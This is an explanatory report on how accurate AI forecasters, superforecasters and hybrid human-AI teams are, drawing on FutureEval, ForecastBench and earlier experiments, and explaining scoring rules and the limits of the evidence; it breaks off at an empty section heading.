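# Division of labor in hybrid teams of human and AI forecasters

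## What is a hybrid forecasting team, and how is its accuracy measured?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing evidence, rather than by extrapolating from past data with a statistical model. Governments, companies and online platforms use it for questions with little usable history, such as whether a government will fall or a company will go public by spring. The forecasters used to be all people, but large language models now answer the same questions. By July 2026, the best models had probably matched elite human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

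An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. A hybrid team is any arrangement in which both human and AI judgment shape one forecast. Examples include an analyst who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and a company that averages its staff's estimates with a model's. Whether such a team is worth having depends on how accurate it is and what it is compared with.

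### Questions, and the people who answer them best

A forecasting question needs an event, a date, and a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast as the probability P(Z = 1 | I), where I is the information the forecaster has at time t, and Z is 1 if the event happens under the rule and 0 if it does not. The question closes at a later date τ. I must exclude anything that becomes known after t, so researchers prefer questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

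Metaculus, an online platform where the public, hand-picked experts and AI forecasters make predictions, runs regular tournaments on such questions. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file its first papers for a stock-market listing before March 15. Good questions are hard to write, and the organisers had to annul 30 of the 327 in the tournament covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

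The idea that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes mostly from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-led teams competed to produce the best probabilities for geopolitical events from large crowds of volunteers (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*). The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. After the second year IARPA stopped funding the other university groups. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the win to training against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking, better algorithms for combining forecasts, and putting the best volunteers in elite teams of "super forecasters".

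The Good Judgment Project picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One volunteer who saw this from the inside told Popular Science, in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, that some of the better members of the team had disappeared.

The term "superforecaster" now covers anyone selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of forecasters stayed accurate two years running, across hundreds of questions, rather than falling back toward the average, as most would if they had only been lucky. By then they were also working with other superforecasters, so the record mixes individual skill with the benefit of a strong team. Metaculus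 has an equivalent group, the Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is the mean of the squares, about 0.047. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%. Scores in the older literature may be on a different scale. The IARPA tournament used Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for Yes and for No, so its scores on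 yes-or-no questions are exactly twice as large.

The Brier score squares the gap because simpler rules reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die and the event "it lands on six". If the score were just the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, an honest 17% would earn 0.72 on average and a false 5% would earn 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the true probability has an expected score of 0.139, against 0.153 for the 5%. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

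Even the most skilled forecaster cannot get a Brier score below 0.139 on the die in the long run. The score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster, so comparing a human, an AI and a team makes sense only if all three answered the same questions.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30%, about 30% occur. The AI forecasters of 2024 were not well calibrated. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* found that when the median forecast of the top bots was 29%, the event happened 12% of the time. This bias is easy to correct, since anyone who knows about it can lower the forecasts afterwards.

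Calibration alone doesn't make a good forecaster, though. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew that in advance and answered 33% to every question would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.22 without knowing anything about any particular question. That forecaster would lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In the 2024 comparison, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No. The difference for the bots was 21 points, and no simple adjustment to their forecasts would supply the knowledge they lacked.

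Metaculus scores its tournaments with logarithms instead of squares. The log score of a forecast is ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 for someone who was certain and right, and minus infinity for someone who had ruled the outcome out. The head-to-head score is the difference between two sides' log scores, times 100. For a team of bots against a team of Pros, on a question that resolves Yes, it is

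100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

and on a question that resolves No the same formula takes each side's probability of No. A positive result favours the bots. Each team's probability on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

One question on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros gave it 78%, partly because he had gone in the two previous years, and the bots gave it 20%. He did not attend. The Pros had therefore given the correct answer, No, a probability of 22% and the bots 80%, so the bots' score was 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.22), or about +129. The table shows that question with two others from the same page, which lists the questions where the Pros and bots differed most, so these scores are extreme examples.

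| Question | Pros | Bots | Outcome | Bots' head-to-head score | Pros' Brier score | Bots' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at the 2025 Super Bowl? | 78% | 20% | No | +129 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| China's youth unemployment above 18.0 for August 2024? | 6% | 62% | Yes | +234 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| A Metaculus bot in the top 100 of a quarterly contest? | 0.7% | 81% | Yes | +475 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

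Between the second row and the third, the gap in Brier scores grows by less than a third, while the head-to-head score doubles. The head-to-head score is logarithmic, so it penalizes a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong far more heavily than the Brier score does, and a single such question can dominate a season. The two sides shared 99 questions in spring 2026, so a 475-point swing on one question would move the average by 4.8 points. The Pros' entire lead that spring was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

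Metaculus results often include two related scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% forecast instead of an opponent's, so a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score averages a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. Because the Peer scores on any question sum to zero, a high score may reflect a good forecaster or weak competitors.

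### Four ways to divide the work

Hybrid teams differ in who sees what first and whose number counts at the end.

In the most familiar arrangement, the model advises and the human decides. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 991 people. Those in the treatment groups could chat with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when the study ran in November 2023. They could ask it for a number, argue with it, or have it criticise a number of their own, and then they entered a forecast themselves. How much the human decides can vary a great deal. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment with three-person teams, some of which could consult a language model. It sorts the members of those teams, after the fact, by how they used the model. "Validators" checked a guess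 they already had, "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with the model, and "Automators" adopted its answer with little added thought, so a team of Automators is in effect an AI forecaster.

Alternatively, both sides forecast independently and a formula combines them. The formula may be a plain average, so that a human's 80% and an AI's 60% become 70%. Schoenegger and colleagues describe SAGE, a system that merged people's forecasts with those of statistical models for a later IARPA contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes a different rule. One person and one AI each give a verdict, which stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The forecasting test of this rule used 1,055 forecasts by 111 people from that competition, plus data from ForecastBench. The test first had to convert every probability to a yes or no,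 which loses information because 51% and 99% become the same answer.

When a formula combines forecasts that humans and AI made separately, neither side can rely on the other, but they also can't exchange reasons. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining separate human and AI predictions of how ventures would fare, but it leaves open whether live collaboration would do better.

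In the override arrangement, the model produces the forecast and a human may change it before anyone uses it. Businesses that forecast sales often work this way. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews several such cases, including a large field experiment in retail where the value of human intervention depended on how uncertain demand was and how far ahead the forecast was. A human also has the last word when taking advice, but must then enter a number, whereas an override system uses the model's number if the human does nothing.

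Finally, people and models can do different steps of the forecasting. In Human Forest, a method Schoenegger and colleagues also describe, a person chose a class of past cases similar to the question, a historical database supplied those cases, and the person checked how often the event had occurred in them before making a forecast. Human Forest predates language models, which can do many more of the steps, from searching the news to drafting the first estimate.

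Real systems mix these. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of stock ordering, a standard algorithm passes its output to a language model, which passes its own to a person who makes the final decision.

### Two tests of a team

A hybrid team can pass either of two tests. Augmentation means that the team is more accurate than the human alone. Complementarity means that it is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone; some authors call this synergy. Both *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) put the second test in terms of losses, a loss being any measure of error, such as the Brier score:

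team's loss < the smaller of the human's loss and the AI's loss

Suppose that on one set of questions the human has an error score of 0.20, the AI 0.12 and the team 0.15. The team's error is a quarter lower than the human's, so it passes the test of augmentation. But it is still 0.03 higher than the AI's, so the AI alone would have given better forecasts. A study that measured only the human and the team would correctly report a 25% improvement, but a manager couldn't use that result to decide whether to keep the team.

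If the human's and the team's scores stay the same but the AI scores 0.18, the team passes both tests. Only the AI's accuracy has changed, so a team's success with a 2023 model is little evidence that the same arrangement would succeed with a 2026 model.

The inequality also sets no minimum margin, so a team that wins by any amount counts as complementary, and a small win may be noise. The inventory study reports a win of about 10% over the better of its two benchmarks, with a probability of roughly one in ten thousand that chance alone would produce it. That probability accounts for variation between participants, but not for variation beyond the three demand patterns tested. Forecasting experiments can have the same weakness. Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people but only six questions in their main study, and an arrangement that suits those six may not suit others.

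Most research tests only whether a team does better than humans alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather experiments on people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. It collected 1,955 comparisons between a team and humans alone. Only 171 of those, about 9%, included a usable measurement of the AI alone, and in that subset the teams did worse on average than the better of the humans alone and the AI alone. Some of the imbalance arises because the review included only experiments with a human-alone condition. Still, all of the experimenters had an AI system they could have tested alone.

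Experimenters probably left out an AI-alone baseline partly because they wanted to know whether the tool helps people, which they could test by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. In addition, when Schoenegger and colleagues designed their forecasting study, the evidence they had was that GPT-4 alone did not significantly beat random guessing in a real tournament, and they thought it reasonable to expect that a human with a model would outperform the model alone. An AI-alone baseline must have seemed a formality then, though it no longer does.

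A chat assistant has no single forecast to score, because it gives people different numbers depending on what they ask. To measure the AI alone, the experimenter has to fix a prompt, a source of news and a number of runs. Metaculus does this for its own simple bots, which generally search the internet, apply a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and submit an aggregate. A better procedure would make a stronger baseline, so the AI's measured accuracy depends partly on the experimenter's choices.

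The human baseline has also become harder to define. The control group in the 2023 experiment used an older language model that gave no direct forecasting support, so the reported gain is relative to people with a weaker assistant. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that human forecasters, including Metaculus's Pros, now use language models too. To the extent that they do, the best "human" scores on record are already those of hybrid teams.

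## How accurate are AI forecasters alone, compared with the best humans?

As of December 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons. Metaculus compares a team of bots with its Pro Forecasters in a tournament series called FutureEval, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters.

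Both use questions that are still open. Earlier claims of parity mostly came from backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened, and these can overstate skill. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before a final statistical correction, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. It may also have retrieved news articles from after the cutoff date.

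### Six seasons of bots against Pros

In spring 2026, ten Pros and 173 bots answered the same 99 FutureEval questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the tournament's other questions, which the Pros never saw, and made the top ten the bot team. This kept bots from being chosen because of luck on the 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that window, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

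The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in every season that included Pros. Negative scores favour the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 |
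| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two teams were equally good. In spring 2026, Metaculus used a one-sided test, which tests only for a lead by the Pros. The equivalent two-sided p-value, about 0.49, is the one to compare with the summer figure. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the p-value.

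A score of −20 means that, averaged on the logarithmic scale, the bots gave the eventual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, and a score of −1.25 means about 99%. The remaining gap is small, but the summer result is consistent with a true lead of several points for either side. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784, according to Wilson).

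The bots showed no improvement relative to the Pros over the first four seasons, but almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. No season in between included Pros, so it isn't clear when the gap narrowed or how suddenly.

Both the models and the code around them changed over that period. Metaculus's own simple bots differ mainly in the model they use, and the best of them used GPT-4o in Q3 2024, o1 in Q1 2025 and o3 in Q2 2025. In spring 2026 the best one used GPT-5.1, while the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later. The code around the model searches for news, runs the model several times and combines the answers. The best simple Metaculus bot finished in the top ten in each of the four tournaments from Q3 2024 to Q2 2025, but came 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

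The AI that matches the Pros is a specialised system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones. This gap matters for anyone planning a hybrid team, since most offices have only a general chatbot.

Individual Pros have done better against bots than the team scores suggest. When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together as individuals in spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison because, with more competitors, it is more likely that one of them places too high or too low by luck.

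The team result is closer partly because combining several bots improves their score. The top-ranked bot of spring 2026 scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros won 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level.

Adding more bots to a team stops helping quite soon. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, slightly worse than the top ten in Q3 2024. In the spring, accuracy also fell once the team grew past about ten bots, then levelled off at around 50. The full pool includes many bots with older or cheaper models, which pull the median away from the better forecasts. The claim that "AI matches the Pros" is therefore about a small group of bots that had already done well on other questions, and a typical bot is still well behind the Pros.

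Results also varied by question type. In spring 2026 the bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the average US gasoline price in April, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. There were only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the differences. A year earlier the bots had lost on all three types by at least 14 points.

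### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench issues questions in rounds of 500. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. A prediction market is a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as an estimate of the event's probability.

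The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems submitted since then have faced newer questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the Brier scores for how hard the questions were.

In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's, which breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information on each, and has another model weigh the forecasts of several models. The test estimated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but a modest human lead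 could also produce a p-value of 0.14 on a limited number of questions. The superforecaster median was still at the top of the table posted with the announcement.

Results differ between dataset questions and market questions. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions, about ten days after a system enters. The institute thinks models may have an advantage on these questions because answering them largely involves looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. Market questions more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

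The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026, which would replace the extrapolation with a direct comparison. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

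### Is the human baseline a fair one?

The sharpest criticism of the parity claim comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026), the benchmark compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts collected in July 2024. Those forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company points to the Good Judgment Project's experiments, which found that teams consistently beat individuals. It also doubts that the market questions are as different as the institute suggests, since one of the institute's examples, whether Messi would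 score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from a sports database.

Superforecasters had raised similar doubts months before. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many superforecasters didn't think this would mean much, partly because new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the baseline by luck.

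FutureEval addresses some of this. Its Pros are a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters, but they make new forecasts each season, on the same questions as the bots and at the same time, and can discuss them. The bots still came within about a point in two consecutive seasons. In July, Good Judgment cited FutureEval in its own favour, noting that the Pros had led every season by a large margin. That was true of the four seasons Metaculus had published by then, the latest of which ended in mid-2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring 2026 result on September 2.

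FutureEval doesn't settle the objection about updating. Questions stay open for at most three days, and Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when they close, so the Pros get no credit for following a story over weeks or months. If people are better at revising forecasts over long periods, neither benchmark would detect it.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd is unfair to the AI, since a median tends to beat most of the individuals in the crowd. That objection applied better to the single models of 2025 than to Cassi's system, which combines several.

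### Do the models copy the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a model could score well by repeating that price. The institute had found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, a leading model of early 2025, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention this, and that nobody had checked whether the new top systems' forecasts also followed the market prices.

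Four weeks later someone did. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, using the benchmark's published data and code. The analysis starts from how ForecastBench scores these questions. Each forecaster's adjusted score, d, is its own Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. Someone who submits exactly that price gets d = 0. The leaderboard then converts d into an index on which higher is better:

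index = (1 − √(d + C)) × 100

Here C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, about 0.077 in August 2026. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. Their d is the difference, −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6.

The formula also gives the score of a forecaster who only copies the price in the prompt. That score, the "copier line", is 70.9. It is a little lower than the score for copying the price on the due date, because the price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate.

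| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the simple models did barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they improved by more than 16 points, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored even better. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the copier line. Some of the top 30 systems also stay very close to the market, and one had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus adds that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market.

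Cassi's system beat even the due-date market price by about four points, so copying the price can't fully explain its score. The humans had the price too, since all 90 market questions in their round included it, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying therefore explains much of the middle of the leaderboard, but not why the top system and the superforecasters are level.

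The evidence that either Cassi or the superforecasters beat the market is weaker. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Considered on their own, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better. Dominus defends considering them separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is a good reason for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for topping the same leaderboard, which may have been partly luck.

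The analysis also found that the index can't be compared between dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. C had risen as harder questions entered the pool, which lowers everyone's index. Comparing Cassi's 76.6 from August with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would therefore wrongly suggest that the humans were ahead.

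### Fed decisions and Senate races

In July 2026, the Financial Times ran a more direct test, comparing an AI forecasting system, market prices and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. It used controls to keep the AI from using later information. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it. The AI's explanations show why, with the one for the April 2026 meeting citing heavy reliance on trackers of market expectations. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

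The superforecasters did better than the market, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates. The gain in Brier score was small, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0064, and a perfect score is 0. If the Fed had held rates, a 100% forecast would have scored 1, the worst possible.

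The test covers only Fed decisions, and with eight scheduled meetings a year it can include only about 14 outcomes. Markets are also unusually well informed about these decisions, which leaves little for any forecaster to add. The test does show that an AI system can match a strong benchmark by relying on it, but a hybrid team whose members already watch the market would gain little from such a system.

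More recently, Good Judgment's superforecasters beat the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, according to its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Their forecasts from the day before the November 2026 midterm elections had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Those scores assumed that the Democrat would win the undecided Alaska race, but the superforecasters scored better either way. They had given the Democrats better odds than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all three. But races on the same night tend to move together, so this may amount to one good call about the national mood. The comparison did not include an AI forecaster.

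### Open tournaments, and questions outside the benchmarks

People and bots compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's simple bots had finished 37th out of 551.

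de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, treats these more as exhibition results than as a strict test. He is a superforecaster who now works with Preseen, and he had written in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, mainly because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Fifty questions leave plenty of room for luck, and so does a field of hundreds of entrants, so the Cup adds little to FutureEval beyond showing that bots can now win places near the top under the same rules as everyone else.

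None of these contests covers every kind of forecast an organisation might want. AI forecasters were much worse at conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the institute tested them in 2025, and its staff told Alexander in November 2026 that they were probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The best human and AI forecasters have also both been wrong about the progress of AI itself. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

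## Do people forecast better with a model's help, and do they beat the model?

People usually forecast somewhat better with a model's help, but far fewer experiments have checked whether they beat the model. In the two that tested this with language models, people using the model typically scored much worse than the model alone. Only a handful of forecasting experiments exist, and most used models that are years out of date.

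### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The largest experiment, IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, predates chatbots. IARPA announced it in 2017 to test whether machine forecasts could improve on a human crowd. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report how their entry, SAGE, did on 398 questions between April and November 2019, on topics ranging from oil prices and flu cases to battle deaths and elections.

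The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. SAGE randomly assigned 547 of them to one of three versions of its website. The first showed charts of past data. The second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a data series from its past values. The third also let people adjust the model. IARPA's test team ran a control group of 538 people on a separate website without charts or machine forecasts. ARIMA forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions, since many had no suitable data series.

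SAGE's best official formula for merging human and machine forecasts had a Brier score of 0.153, and the best method for the control group had 0.170, so SAGE's error was about 10% lower. (Both numbers are half the published ones, which use the 0-to-2 version of the score.)

Very little of that gain came from putting machine forecasts into the formula. Benjamin and colleagues found that applying SAGE's formula to the control group's forecasts alone would have produced 31% of the improvement. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users brought it to 97%, and the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%. The increase from 31% to 97% is hard to interpret because adding those users doubled the size of the crowd, and about two-thirds of them could see machine forecasts on some questions. The models may have helped by changing people's minds, or SAGE may have won mostly because it had more people and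 a better way of combining their forecasts.

Seeing a model's forecast made little difference to the average user's score. The researchers standardised individual scores so that the average was 0 and lower was better. People who saw only charts averaged 0.051, those who also saw the model's forecast averaged 0.039, and the control group, who saw neither, averaged −0.021. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of about 1. Skilled forecasters did benefit from the model's forecasts, scoring −0.618 on questions with charts, against −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group.

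In a rough comparison on 153 SAGE questions, two of its statistical models beat a simple average of human forecasts but did slightly worse than the best formula for combining them. Adding model forecasts to the human combination lowered Brier scores by another 2% to 3%, and showing model forecasts to people beforehand lowered scores by 6%, although neither effect was statistically significant by itself. SAGE therefore probably beat both its forecasters and its models, but narrowly. Those models could only extrapolate from data and couldn't read the news.

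The more practical benefit was that an organisation could spread the same number of people over more questions. When the researchers deleted a random share of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less if machine forecasts were included.

### Six questions and two GPT-4 assistants

In the best-known experiment with a language model, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people on Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant they were given. Each of the six questions asked for a quantity, such as the closing value of a stock index, that would be known about five weeks later, at the end of December 2023.

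The researchers built two assistants from GPT-4 Turbo, neither with internet access. They gave one extensive advice on how superforecasters work, and told the other to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). They expected the second to help less.

Participants forecast quantities rather than probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use a Brier score. Instead, they took the distance between each forecast and the true value, trimmed the extremes, and divided by the spread of the control group's errors on that question. Lower scores are better. The control group averaged 0.89, people with the superforecasting assistant 0.68 (24% lower), and people with the overconfident assistant 0.64 (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant (p = 0.391).

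The researchers also asked each assistant for its own forecasts. The table compares the errors of those forecasts with the average errors of the people who used that assistant.

| Question | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with overconfident assistant | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
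| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
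| US dollar against the ruble | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |

The overconfident assistant's forecasts were worse on all six questions, yet its users did better than the other group on three of them. On flights, their error was a fifth of the other group's, although their assistant's forecast was 46% too high. So people can't simply have copied the assistant's forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through quantities with a capable model makes people think harder.

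The assistants may also have helped mainly by preventing wild guesses. The researchers also scored each group's median forecast, which a few wild guesses barely affect. With the Bitcoin question left out, the median forecast of the overconfident assistant's group scored 0.28, worse than the control group's 0.15, even though the group's members were more accurate on average. One would expect this if the assistant made the worst guesses less extreme but moved the typical guess in the wrong direction.

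The researchers left out the Bitcoin question because it had distorted the main result. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of computing speed that is an enormous number, but many people seem to have entered something closer to the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The overconfident assistant led its users to median forecasts about 100,000 times higher than those of the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant (p = 0.024). There were only six questions, so one confusing question was enough to change which assistant looked better. The researchers chose to exclude it after seeing the data, so the result without it is a plausible reading rather than a planned test.

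Many studies of AI at work have found that weaker workers gain most. Schoenegger and colleagues predicted the same for forecasting, but found no difference in gains between more and less skilled people (p = 0.951 for the superforecasting assistant). They measured skill with only three short probability questions, plus a guess at what other participants would answer. In the control group, the "high-skill" half did only slightly better than the rest on the main questions, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.232). The test had little power to find a skill effect, so it can't contradict SAGE's finding that only skilled forecasters gained from seeing a model.

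The assistants did not reliably improve the crowd's accuracy either. Over all six questions, the superforecasting group's median forecast was about as accurate as the control group's. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. If everyone receives the same advice, each person's forecast may improve without the group learning anything new.

The experiment's main weakness is its control group, which used an older chatbot, DaVinci-003, that was instructed not to give forecasts. The researchers included a chatbot so that every group would put in similar effort. With this control group, the 24% to 28% gain combines the effect of a better model with that of a model that gives forecasts. No group worked without an assistant, and the researchers concede that assistants could in principle make people forecast worse than they would alone, though they think this unlikely.

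The experiment also can't show complementarity, because the researchers didn't score the assistants' own forecasts the same way as the human forecasts. They queried the assistants directly and reported percentage errors. The superforecasting assistant's forecasts for the ruble and the number of flights were close enough that copying them might have beaten most participants, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

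### Predicting the results of an experiment

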